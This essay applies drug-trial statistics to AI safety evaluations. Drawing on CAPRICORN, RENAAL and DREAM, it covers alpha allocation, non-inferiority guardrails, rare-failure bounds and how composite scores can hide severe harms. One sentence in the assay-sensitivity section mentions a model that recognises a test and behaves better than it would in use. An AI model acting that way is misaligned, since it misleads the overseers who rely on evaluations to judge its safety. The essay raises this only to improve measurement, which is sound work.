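The CAPRICORN trial shows how much the division of alpha can matter. It compared the heart drug carvedilol with a placebo in 1,959 people who had recently had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping weakly. The original primary endpoint was death from any cause.

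While the trial was running, its data monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, which would have left the trial with too little power. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, the steering committee responded by adding a more common outcome, death or hospital admission for cardiovascular problems. It assigned an alpha of 0.045 to this combined endpoint and left 0.005 for death alone. The overall death rate doesn't show which group is doing better, so the stated reason for the change doesn't suggest that the steering committee was trying to favor the drug.

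It turned out to be an unlucky choice. Wiki Journal Club gives these results:

| Endpoint | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | p-value | Share of alpha | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.07) | 0.296 | 0.045 | No |
| Death from any cause | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) | 0.031 | 0.005 | No |

A hazard ratio of 0.77 means that patients on carvedilol died at a 23% lower rate than patients on placebo. Deaths were 12% in the carvedilol group and 15% in the placebo group. This result would have been a success under the original plan, but the trial failed on both endpoints under the revised plan.

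The result for deaths would still not have been significant if each endpoint had been tested at 0.025, or under Holm's procedure. A rule passing the combined endpoint's share of the significance level to deaths would not have helped either, because the combined endpoint failed. The committee could have claimed an effect on deaths only by allocating at least 0.031 to that endpoint or by testing it first at the full 0.05. It had expected an effect on deaths to be harder to show than one on the combined endpoint, but it was easier.

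If the researchers could have claimed success either on the combined endpoint at 0.045 or on deaths at 0.05, the chance of a false positive would have been somewhere between 5% and 9.5%. That is why the trial counts as a failure, although it is hard to accept that a drug that seems to save lives failed because of a change in the paperwork. Under EMEA's document, which appeared the year after the trial's results, a benefit on something as important as mortality needs support from further studies if the trial missed its primary objective.

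FDA had such support. *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*, in Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly, reported that FDA's advisory committee voted on January 7, 2003, that other carvedilol trials and experience with similar drugs (beta blockers) supported the new use. FDA approved carvedilol on March 27 for reducing cardiovascular deaths in these patients. The prescribing information, *Coreg PI*, also describes a trial in 2,289 people with severe heart failure, which ended early because carvedilol had cut deaths by 35%.

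The label gives the p-value for deaths in CAPRICORN as 0.03 and says that another endpoint showed no significant improvement. It doesn't tell doctors that the result for deaths missed its threshold. (Accounts of the trial differ on some details. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly gives the threshold as 0.004, and the label describes the combined endpoint as including admissions for any cause.)

The carvedilol case became a precedent when FDA (2020), in a briefing document for a meeting about another heart drug, sacubitril/valsartan, listed it among four examples of approval after a trial missed its primary endpoint. The document called such approvals "unusual but not unprecedented." The sacubitril/valsartan trial had a one-sided p-value of 0.029, above the agreed threshold of 0.024. The advisers voted 12 to 1 that the trial, perhaps with help from earlier studies, supported some use of the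 drug. The Hospitalist reported that Cynthia Chauhan, the panel's consumer representative, asked whether this would open a "floodgate" for other failed trials. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, replied that such reanalysis should be rare, conservative and justified by a compelling public interest.

An AI developer could make a similar argument if B missed a threshold but several earlier models with the same training had improved in the same way. The argument would be weaker without an outside body like FDA to judge it. In both drug cases, outside advisers who knew about the missed threshold weighed the other evidence. A developer that makes an exception for its own model is judging its own work, so it should at least publish the threshold, the miss and the evidence that it thinks justifies the exception.

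### Choosing an order for safety metrics

FDA says that researchers often rank endpoints by clinical relevance or by likelihood of success. EMEA mentions ranking them by time order, seriousness and the investigator's particular interests. For AI safety metrics, I would start with how severe a single failure could be, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how many people it could affect. Here are rough judgments for the eight metrics.

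| Metric | A serious failure | Can anyone undo it? | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-harm assistance | Many deaths | No | Potentially anyone |
| Self-harm replies | A death | No | Users in crisis |
| Direct harmful compliance | Fraud, stalking, violence | Sometimes | Targets of any ill-meaning user |
| Jailbreak success | The same | Sometimes | Targets of more determined users |
| Prompt-injection success | Stolen data or money | Money sometimes, data rarely | Users whose model reads outside material |
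| Deception | A decision based on false information | Often | Users who rely on the answer |
| Sycophancy | A mistake that nobody corrects | Often | Most users |
| Over-refusal | A user without help | Usually | Most users |

People will disagree with some of these rows, and the ranking also depends on the product. Prompt injection should rank higher if the model can read email and make payments, and much lower if it only answers questions from a closed set of documents. Exposure should include people who never use the model, since most victims of a biological weapon would not be users.

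If the developer tested the metrics in a fixed sequence from the top of the table to the bottom, it could make no claims for B. Testing would stop at severe-harm assistance or, without that metric, at self-harm replies, where the p-value is 0.38. Rare failures leave little room to show an improvement, so a sequence ordered only by severity will often stop at the first step, even for a model that is better in many ways.

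Ordering metrics purely by likelihood of success has the opposite fault. A developer usually knows from pilot runs where its new model has improved, so it can put those metrics first and the doubtful ones last. If the final evaluation uses new prompts, the error rate will still be correct. The sequence would then produce a series of valid claims, but the metrics that might embarrass the developer would come last, where failing them would not affect the earlier claims.

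Metrics for grave and irreversible harms should be guardrails, separate from the ranked list, with samples large enough to detect a worsening that matters. The ranked list can then cover the metrics on which the evaluation has a fair chance of showing progress, in order of importance. For B, these could be direct harmful compliance, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy, as in the first sequence. Direct compliance comes before jailbreaks because it takes no skill to exploit, and sycophancy comes last because people can usually recover from its effects. Self-harm replies would need many more prompts to serve as a guardrail, and the developer should probably pay for them.

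Statisticians can calculate how each order would affect statistical power, but they are no better placed than others to judge whether a leaked medical record is worse than a thousand needless refusals. The people accountable for releasing the model should make that judgment, with advice from specialists in each kind of harm and, where possible, from people exposed to it. The team whose launch depends on the results should not make the final decision. An outside evaluator or a regulator would be more credible, and a safety group that can't see the pilot results would be a workable second choice.

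The developer should also keep the same order from one model to the next, because an order written for B alone might reflect what the developer already knew about B. If the developer wrote the order two releases earlier, nobody could have tailored it to B's strengths. The developer would need to date and explain any change since then.

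## Look for harm by different rules

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a real harm harder to detect, as the severe-harm assistance example showed. The more metrics the correction covers, the harder detection becomes.

Suppose a harm has risen just enough for a single test at the 5% level to detect the increase 80% of the time. The true difference is then 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. A Bonferroni correction for eight metrics raises that threshold to 2.73, so the test detects the increase only slightly more than half the time.

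| Metrics in the family | Threshold for each p-value | Chance of detecting the rise | Extra prompts needed to get back to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | None |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 53% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% | 90% |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 34% | 111% |

If a developer added twelve metrics to an eight-metric report, its chance of detecting this rise would fall from 53% to 41%, even if it tested for the harm exactly as before.

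### Flags and formal claims

Drug regulators treat the search for harm differently. EMEA's 2002 document says that when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks, adjusting for multiplicity is "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It also gives p-values little weight for side effects, because a large difference in a serious side effect is worrying whatever its p-value. If deaths rise, the agency may refuse a license even if the trial's plan included no formal test of deaths. The 2017 draft revision kept the warning against adjusting tests that flag possible risks, according to *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies* (Benda, 2017). That talk gives the personal views of a statistician at Germany's drug regulator.

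FDA's multiplicity guidance covers safety outcomes only if researchers plan to test formal hypotheses about them. By the same rule, a developer that wants to claim "B is less likely to help with biological weapons" needs the same error control as for any other claim, but a developer that scans forty metrics for signs of trouble does not.

The international guideline ICH E9, which the FDA published in 1998, accepts adjusting for multiple comparisons when researchers run hypothesis tests on safety data, but says that missing a real effect is usually a greater concern than raising a false alarm. It also advises care in interpreting unadjusted significant results.

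### False alarms

That advice is needed because uncorrected flags are often false. If B is no different from A, eight independent tests have an 18% chance of showing at least one false worsening, the same as for a false improvement. With forty tests, the chance rises to 64%. False alarms take up experts' time and can delay a better model. A team that has investigated several false alarms may also ignore the next flag.

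The best response to a flag is to run a new, larger test. Suppose a developer flags every metric on which B is significantly worse, then repeats those tests on new prompts with four times the sample. An unchanged metric has a 2.5% chance of being flagged and, if flagged, a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse again in the retest. With forty unchanged metrics, only about one report in forty would contain a false worsening that appeared in both tests. The rise in the table above would still have an 80% chance of being flagged, and the larger test would almost certainly confirm it. A Bonferroni correction across forty metrics would detect it only 34% of the time.

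The developer could also flag weaker evidence, such as any worsening with a one-sided p-value below 0.10. This would catch the same rise 94% of the time, but would also produce about four false alarms per forty unchanged metrics.

The retest has to be larger than the first test, because one of the same size would miss the real rise one time in five, and the developer might then conclude that the harm had not increased. The developer also has to publish both results and can't keep retesting until one looks good. If the harm is severe, the developer should hold the release until the retest is done.

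*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) handled a flag in roughly this way. The study tested whether language models give better answers when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. When the models also received instructions on how to respond to that state, 6 of 72 cases failed a basic safety check, against 1 of 72 in the comparison group. The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction. The researchers reported the difference as non-significant but gave its 95% interval, from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 15.7 more, and marked it for follow-up. A reader who saw only the corrected p-value would probably have seen no reason to follow up.

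The case for correction is much stronger if a flag stops a release by itself. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) writes that in Spotify's online experiments, which compare two versions of a product, a decision to abort because some metric got worse requires a correction across all the metrics.

### The non-inferiority test

Flags can reveal harm, but a report without flags doesn't show that a model is safe. In *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials*, Fleming argues that researchers establish safety only when their data rule out an unacceptable increase in risk.

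A newer model may be less safe than the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four, but the researchers rely only on the rises in Grok and GPT because several of the other changes were within sampling noise.

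A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is materially worse, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject it:

1. Before the evaluation, set the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening you will tolerate.
2. Subtract the old model's failure rate from the new model's, and calculate a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference.
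3. If the upper limit of the interval is below the margin, the new model passes. Otherwise it fails.

If the new model's failure rate has really risen by the margin or more, the model has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A small evaluation produces a wide interval, so the model usually doesn't pass, whereas an ordinary test on the same data would usually show "no significant worsening".

In an ordinary test for harm, a stricter alpha makes a real increase easier to miss, but in a non-inferiority test it gives more protection, because alpha limits the chance of clearing a harmful model. A developer that finds a 2.5% chance of this error too high for a catastrophic harm can require a 99% interval to stay below the margin.

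A new model can be significantly worse than the old one and still pass. Suppose A refused 40 of 1,000 harmless requests and B refused 63, counts that match the p-value of 0.020 for over-refusal. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.2. B would pass if the allowed margin were 5 points but fail if it were 3. In both cases, the report should state that B refuses more harmless requests.

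EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes this test and applies it to side effects as well as benefits. The guideline still seems to be a draft. EMA opened it for comment from November 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026, and the guideline's web page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), now lists the consultation as closed. The final version will replace guidance from 2000 and 2005.

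### A weak test makes models look alike

The draft also warns that poor measurement usually makes two treatments look more alike. This makes it harder to show with an ordinary test that one is better, but easier to conclude wrongly that one is no worse. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists "assay sensitivity".

Suppose A actually gives severe help in 0.2% of attempts and B in 0.8%, and the margin is 0.5 points. B should fail, because the difference is 0.6 points. But if the grading model misses half of the successes, the measured rates will be around 0.1% and 0.4%, and with enough attempts B will pass because the measured difference is only 0.3 points. The same can happen if the attackers are unskilled, if the test includes prompts that every model refuses, or if a model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would in use.

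EMA prefers to include a placebo group to check whether the trial detects the older drug's known effect. An AI developer can include a third model that it knows to be unsafe, such as a version without safety training. If that model also scores close to zero, the evaluation can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, so B's pass means very little.

### Choosing the margin

A's rate of severe-harm assistance was only 0.2%, so a margin of 0.5 percentage points would let B's rate rise to almost 0.7%, about three and a half times as high. A margin of 0.1 points would let it rise by half. For over-refusal, where a failure usually wastes some of the user's time, a margin of several points might be reasonable.

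EMA says that when the concern is safety, the margin should rest on a clinical judgment, such as how much added risk would be acceptable. For AI, the developer could start with the number of people likely to attempt the harm. If 10,000 people a year seriously sought the model's help with it and the test resembled their attempts, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow up to 50 more successes a year, and a margin of 0.1 points up to 10. Neither number looks tolerable for biological weapons, which suggests that the developer needs safeguards besides the model's refusals.

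The easiest mistake is to choose whatever margin the budget allows. EMA calls it bad practice to set "an arbitrary achievable margin" when no feasible trial could rule out a difference that matters. Researchers should instead admit that they can't show what they hoped to. EMA also strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the results.

Fleming would let the threshold for unacceptable risk depend on how strong the evidence of benefit is. That seems fair for demonstrated benefits, but EMA does not let a company justify a wider efficacy margin with advantages it merely expects. Likewise, B's developer shouldn't widen the margin for severe harm just because it hopes B will resist jailbreaks better.

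A margin can also be a ratio. According to INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, the FDA issued guidance in 2008 that required makers of diabetes drugs to compare the rate of serious heart problems in patients taking the drug with the rate in the control group. The upper 95% confidence limit for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.3. At A's rate of 0.2%, the same standard would require roughly 100,000 attempts per model.

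### B fails the guardrail

Suppose the developer's plan had set a margin of 0.5 percentage points for severe-harm assistance. The observed increase is 0.3 points, but its approximate 95% interval, given in the first section, reaches 0.8. This exceeds the margin, so B fails the guardrail. Under the plan, the developer can't claim that B is safer than A or that B improved on direct harmful compliance, even though the p-value for that improvement is 0.004.

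Failing does not show that B is materially worse, because the interval also includes zero. The developer could write: "B gave severe help in 5 of 1,000 attempts and A in 2. Our test was too small to rule out a larger increase than we had said we would tolerate."

With so few successes, the bell-curve approximation behind the 0.8 is rough. A developer would do better to use exact methods, which count the possible outcomes directly, or score methods, which calculate the uncertainty at each candidate rate instead of the observed one. Newcombe's score method, which Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used for their safety failures, gives an interval from −0.3 to about 1.0 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.45 instead of 0.26. The choice of method matters most when neither model fails, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the developer knew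 both rates perfectly. With no failures in 1,000 attempts per model, Newcombe's upper limit is 0.38 points.

### How many attempts a guardrail needs

If A and B have the same true rate p, the number of attempts per model that gives B an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

attempts per model = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

If the rate is 0.2%, a margin of 0.5 points requires about 1,250 attempts per model. A margin of 0.1 points requires about 31,000, because cutting the margin to a fifth multiplies the required sample by 25.

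The first figure, 1,250 attempts, is too low. Each model would succeed only two or three times on average, and an unchanged B would pass under Newcombe's method only about 58% of the time. Reaching 80% takes around 1,800 attempts. With the 1,000 attempts in the example, an unchanged B would fail slightly more often than it passed. The formula is accurate enough at 31,000 attempts.

Running more attempts does not fix a margin that is too wide. If the true rate of severe help is 0.2% for model A and 0.5% for model B, the difference is within a margin of 0.5 percentage points, and about 14,000 attempts per model would give B an 80% chance of passing. If it passed, B would count as "not materially worse" than A, even though it gives severe help two and a half times as often.

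Requiring a product to pass several guardrails calls for a larger sample, as does claiming that it is better on every metric. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) show in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that each guardrail test needs more power as the number of guardrails grows. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, an unchanged product will pass all ten less than 11% of the time.

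The plan for A and B leaves guardrails out of the Bonferroni count because the new model has to pass every guardrail, so adding another can't make a false pass more likely. Schultzberg's later paper gives a different reason, which doesn't carry over to AI safety. He argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no damage if the product really improved on another metric, because releasing it is then correct. This may be true of a music app, but if B really complies with fewer harmful requests and gives more severe help, calling it safer would be a serious mistake.

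### When nobody sees a failure

Developers often find no failures at all on the worst harms, and zero is easy to misread. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is close to:

upper limit = 3 / n

If n attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 approximates −ln 0.05. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the number is 3.7.) After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rare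 unsafe answers from a well-trained model may be.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. A clean result, meaning zero failures, is still consistent with a harm rate of 0.57%. Kaur also asks how well a clean result distinguishes two models when one is twice as harmful as the other. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, they would get a clean result 0.5% and 7% of the time, so zero failures is strong evidence that the developer has the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, those chances rise to 59% and 77%, and a clean result is only weak evidence.

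For rare harms, Kaur therefore recommends better attacks over more prompts. Consider an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that campaign fails once, the failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. The evidence depends on the difference between the two success rates, so a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against both models can't distinguish them.

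*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers another way to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure directly. In its tests, 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, which leaves an upper limit of 0.15% for each model and no way to rank them. The method makes failures more common by reversing the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's output scores, measures the failure rate there, and uses that to estimate the rate in the model being tested. This could save many runs, but the estimate depends on the failure rate changing predictably between the two versions of the model.

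The rule of three also assumes independent attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers from each model to each prompt. About 82% of the prompt-model pairs produced no failures, while a small number accounted for most of the failures and several failed all three times. A developer that collects ten answers to each of 300 prompts has 3,000 answers, but they may provide little more information than 300 independent attempts. In that case, a result with no failures would rule out failure rates above about 1%, not 0.1%.

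Drug regulators face the same limit. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 1,500 has could still affect as many as 1 in 500 people. One that appears only after a year could be absent in the 100 and still affect as many as 3 in 100. FDA accepts that no pre-approval trial program can be large enough to find every risk, and expects some to appear only once many thousands of people take the drug. AI developers should also expect to find some failures only after release, and they need a way to detect them and to restrict or withdraw the model.

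## Combine metrics without hiding harm

A developer with eight metrics often wants to report one number. A composite score combines several metrics by averaging them, weighting them or counting a failure on any of them. If the formula is fixed in advance, the score needs only one statistical test, but it can improve while the most serious harm it measures gets worse.

### More events and more power

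Drug researchers often combine several outcomes into one composite to collect more events. A heart trial may count every patient who has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies, because each of these alone may be too rare to study in a trial of reasonable size.

The same approach works for AI. Suppose a developer tracks five kinds of unsafe output, each of which occurs in 2% of an old model's answers and 1.5% of a new model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in one kind, the developer needs about 10,800 prompts per model. If no answer falls into two kinds, the share of answers with any unsafe output drops from 10% to 7.5%, and about 2,000 prompts per model are enough.

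This saving depends on all five rates falling. If only three fall, the combined rate drops to 8.5% and the developer needs about 5,800 prompts. EMEA warns drug makers about the same problem, because a component that doesn't respond to the treatment adds only noise.

A composite also helps when one event can prevent another. If a trial measures time to hospital admission, a drug that kills patients before they are admitted could seem to keep people out of hospital. EMEA therefore recommends including death in the endpoint. An AI evaluation has a similar problem if it ends each conversation at the first severe output, because the more dangerous model then has fewer chances to produce mild ones.

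*Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, a review of 194 trials, found that trials with composite outcomes had fewer patients than other trials (a median of 409 against 584) and about the same rate of significant results. The estimated effect was consistent across all components in only 43% of the trials with composites.

### The regulators' conditions

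The FDA says that a composite describes a drug's overall effect only if its components are reasonably similar in importance. Otherwise the drug may mainly affect the least important event, or even worsen a more important one, while the total still looks favorable. The EMEA adds that researchers should expect the treatment to affect all the components similarly, and that it should at least not worsen the more serious ones.

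Both agencies want separate results for every component. These results need no correction for multiplicity if they only help explain the composite, but they need it if the drug maker wants to make a claim about a component. Finding no significant increase in deaths is weak reassurance, so EMEA suggests that the plan state how large an increase in the serious components the trial could rule out. The final report should give the estimates and confidence intervals for those components.

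EMEA also doesn't let a drug maker claim that its drug reduces "mortality and the necessity for liver transplantation" if the trial's endpoint was "death or liver transplantation" and few patients died. The drug maker should still count the deaths, because a patient who died without a transplant did not do well.

### Two drug trials, RENAAL and DREAM

The RENAAL trial tested losartan, a blood pressure drug, in 1,513 people with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. *Effects of losartan on renal and cardiovascular outcomes* (Brenner, Cooper and colleagues, 2001) reports that 327 patients on losartan and 359 on placebo reached the composite endpoint, a 16% reduction in risk (p = 0.02). FDA's guidance breaks down the first events by type, and the trial report gives losartan's effect on each type.

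| Event | Share of first events | Effect of losartan |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys | 52% | 25% lower risk |
| End-stage kidney disease | 19% | 28% lower risk |
| Death | 29% | None |

This is good evidence that losartan protects the kidneys, but the claim "losartan reduces kidney failure and death" would be false. Including deaths in the composite also made the benefit look smaller. If losartan cut the risk of the two kidney events by about a quarter and had no effect on deaths, the composite should fall by roughly 18%, close to the observed 16%.

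The shares in the table count only each patient's first event. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died appears only under creatinine, so FDA also wants an analysis of every event of each type. Likewise, if a grader stops at the first violation in a long task, an AI agent that breaks a minor rule early on and deletes a customer's files an hour later will count as a mild failure.

*Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes* (Gerstein, Yusuf and colleagues, 2006) reports results from the DREAM trial, in which 5,269 people at high risk of diabetes received rosiglitazone or a placebo. The drug reduced the combined endpoint of a new diabetes diagnosis or death by 60%. Almost all of that reduction came from fewer diabetes diagnoses, the milder component (American College of Cardiology, *Diabetes Reduction Assessment With Ramipril and Rosiglitazone Medication*, 2010).

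| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 11.6% | 26.0% | Below 0.001 |
| New diabetes | 10.6% | 25.0% | Below 0.001 |
| Death | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.70 |
| Heart failure (not in the composite) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Cardiovascular events (not in the composite) | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0.08 |

Montori, Isley and Guyatt (2007), in *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs*, call it a mistake to read the DREAM trial's result as a 60% reduction in "death or diabetes". They would instead say that the drug reduced diagnoses of diabetes by 62% and had no effect on deaths. They suppose that the researchers included death in case the drug killed patients before they could be diagnosed, a possibility they find implausible.

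Fourteen people on rosiglitazone and two on placebo developed heart failure. The composite didn't include heart failure, so a breakdown of its components would not have revealed this harm. Gerstein and colleagues describe the overall rates of cardiovascular events as much the same in both groups, whereas the American College of Cardiology sees a trend toward more events with the drug.

### How often composites mislead

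Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, reviewed 40 trials published in 2008. In 28 of them, the components of the composite outcome were not of similar importance, and 20 of those combined death with hospital admission. In 16 trials, the effect on the composite was significant but the effect on its most important component was not. Eleven of those 16 abstracts falsely implied that the effect applied to the most important component, usually by naming a whole class of events, such as "major cardiovascular events". The label "unsafe outputs" in an AI report can mislead readers in the same way.

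In another of the 40 trials, the composite of death or non-fatal heart attack improved significantly while deaths rose significantly.

Four research teams created their composite after the trial. In three cases, the planned composite was not significant and the new one was. One team replaced a composite that had a p-value of 0.68 with one that had a p-value of 0.008. An AI developer who did the same with eight metrics could choose from 247 composites of two or more metrics.

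A newer review, *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials* (Nunes da Silva, Conceição and colleagues, 2025), covered 91 trials from 2019 and 2020 whose composite outcomes included death. It found evidence in 23 of them that the effect on the composite differed from the effect on death. In 17 of the 23, the composite understated the effect on death. In one comparison of two heart treatments, deaths were 35% more common with one treatment, a significant difference, while the composite outcome was only 16% more common, which was not significant. A composite can therefore hide a harm even if none of its other components improves.

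In the other six trials, the composite and deaths moved in opposite directions. In one, strokes and deaths together fell by 17% while deaths alone rose from 27 to 36. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because in five of the six trials the confidence interval for deaths was consistent with no effect.

### Mild and severe outputs from A and B

Suppose B's developer gives both models 1,000 prompts and sorts the unsafe outputs by severity. A mild output might be an insult, and a severe one might be real help with a biological weapon. The severe counts match those for severe-harm assistance in the eight-metric example.

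| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild unsafe outputs | 100 | 60 |
| Severe unsafe outputs | 2 | 5 |
| Any unsafe output | 102 (10.2%) | 65 (6.5%) |

The rate of unsafe outputs falls by more than a third, with a p-value of about 0.003. The whole improvement comes from the mild outputs, while severe outputs rise from 2 to 5. The developer could still call B significantly safer based on a correct calculation.

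"Any unsafe output" counts an insult and help with a weapon equally. If a severe output counts as much as w mild ones, the scores are:

A: 100 + 2w

B: 60 + 5w

The scores are equal when 3w = 40, so B scores worse if one severe output counts for more than about 13.3 mild ones. Few people would consider 13 insults as bad as one successful request for help with a biological weapon, so B scores worse under any plausible weighting of these two harms.

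| Weight of a severe output | A's score | B's score | B minus A, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 65 | −37 (−61 to −13) |
| 3 | 106 | 75 | −31 (−59 to −3) |
| 10 | 120 | 110 | −10 (−67 to 47) |
| 30 | 160 | 210 | +50 (−107 to 207) |
| 100 | 300 | 560 | +260 (−258 to 778) |

B's advantage stops being significant at a weight of about 3.5, long before the scores cross. At high weights, the seven severe outputs determine the result, and they are too few to show a significant difference in either direction. The composite had high power only because it weighted the common, mild outputs the same as the rare, severe ones. If the developer cares mainly about severe harm, a composite can't replace a larger test for it.

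The developer could follow EMEA's rule on wording and write: "B gave fewer mild unsafe outputs than A (60 against 100 per 1,000 prompts) but a greater number of severe ones (5 against 2). Our test can't rule out an increase of 8 per 1,000 in severe outputs."

### Weights that nobody chose

A composite metric has weights even if nobody chose them. In a count of events, for example, the most frequent event has the most influence. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* makes this point about kidney disease trials, where the most common event can determine the result even if it isn't the most important one.

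Averaging percentages causes a similar problem, because a rare harm can hardly affect the average even when all metrics have equal weights. If the developer averaged the failure rates on its eight metrics, the rise in severe-harm assistance from 0.2% to 0.5% would raise the average by about 0.04 points. A 4-point fall in jailbreak success would lower it by 0.5 points, about 13 times as much.

Overlapping metrics give extra weight to whatever they share. Suppose B differs from A only in refusing more requests. Its rates of direct harmful compliance, jailbreak success and prompt-injection success each fall by 4 points, its over-refusal rises by 10 points, and the other four rates stay the same. The average of the eight falls by 0.25 points, so B looks safer. If the developer had included only one of those three metrics, the average of the remaining six would have risen by 1 point and B would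 have looked worse.

According to *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, the usual advice for drug trials is to choose components that are biologically related but not highly correlated. An AI developer can keep all three attack metrics and average them into one attack score before combining it with the other metrics. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give attacks relative to over-refusal, because correlations and measures of effective dimensionality can't determine that.

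Sha and Zhao tested how much the choice of weights affects rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six capability scores. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights, and the model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. Twenty-three models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven.

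The choice of tests also affected the ranking. When Sha and Zhao removed the exam score, which nearly duplicates the reasoning score, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. That leader ranked only 441st in mathematics, so the average was a poor guide for choosing a model for mathematics. These are capability scores, and safety averages may be more or less stable.

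Some pairs of metrics don't combine well under any weights. Suppose two metrics have the same spread across models and a correlation of ρ. If the composite gives more weight to one, it follows that metric more closely and the other less closely. Equal weights are the best compromise, and Sha and Zhao prove that the composite's correlation with each metric is then:

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The leaderboard's mathematics and multi-step reasoning scores correlate at −0.64 among 188 well-known models, so the best compromise between them correlates at only 0.42 with each. When two metrics are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.96, the best compromise correlates at 0.99 with each, but combining them adds little.

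The formula also applies to the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between these two abilities. At those values, a single score could correlate with both at no more than about 0.34 to 0.41, so the developer should report the two abilities separately.

### Severity weights

The most direct alternative is to choose the weights openly, before the evaluation. The developer could ask specialists how many mild outputs they would accept to prevent one severe output. If they answered 50, A would score 200 and B 310. People outside the company should have a say in the weights, as they should in the order of the metrics.

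Combining harms into one score is defensible when they can be traded against each other and people roughly agree on the rate. For example, a developer might weigh a rude reply against a needless refusal, because both waste a user's time. If experts' estimates of the rate run from 5 to 500, a score based on the average would hide a disagreement that determines which model ranks first.

In that case the developer can publish the break-even weight, about 13 for A and B, so readers can compare it with the weight they would choose. This figure is uncertain too. If B's true increase in severe outputs is 8 per 1,000, the top of the approximate 95% interval, the break-even weight is 5. If B doesn't actually increase severe outputs, it is better at any weight.

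### Worst-component scores

For some harms, no number of improvements on other metrics should offset a worsening. A worst-component score prevents such trade-offs because it depends only on the metric with the worst result.

One way to put the metrics on a common scale before combining them is to divide the largest worsening within each metric's 95% interval by its non-inferiority margin. For severe-harm assistance, B's interval reaches 0.8 points and the margin is 0.5, which gives 1.6. For over-refusal, the interval reaches 4.2 points and the margin is 5, which gives 0.84. B's worst-component score is the larger of the two, 1.6. A score of 1 or more means that B has failed at least one guardrail metric, and fewer harmful answers on other metrics can't lower the score.

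This score is suitable for deciding whether to release a model that might cause grave or irreversible harm. It is a poor measure of progress, because B could improve on seven metrics without changing its score. It also depends heavily on the margins.

Some developers might use the observed changes instead of the limits of the intervals. The worst of many noisy results then looks bad even if nothing has changed. On average, an unchanged model will appear about 1.4 standard errors worse on the worst of eight independent metrics and about 2.2 standard errors worse on the worst of forty, so a developer could improve its score just by running fewer evaluations.

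### The win ratio

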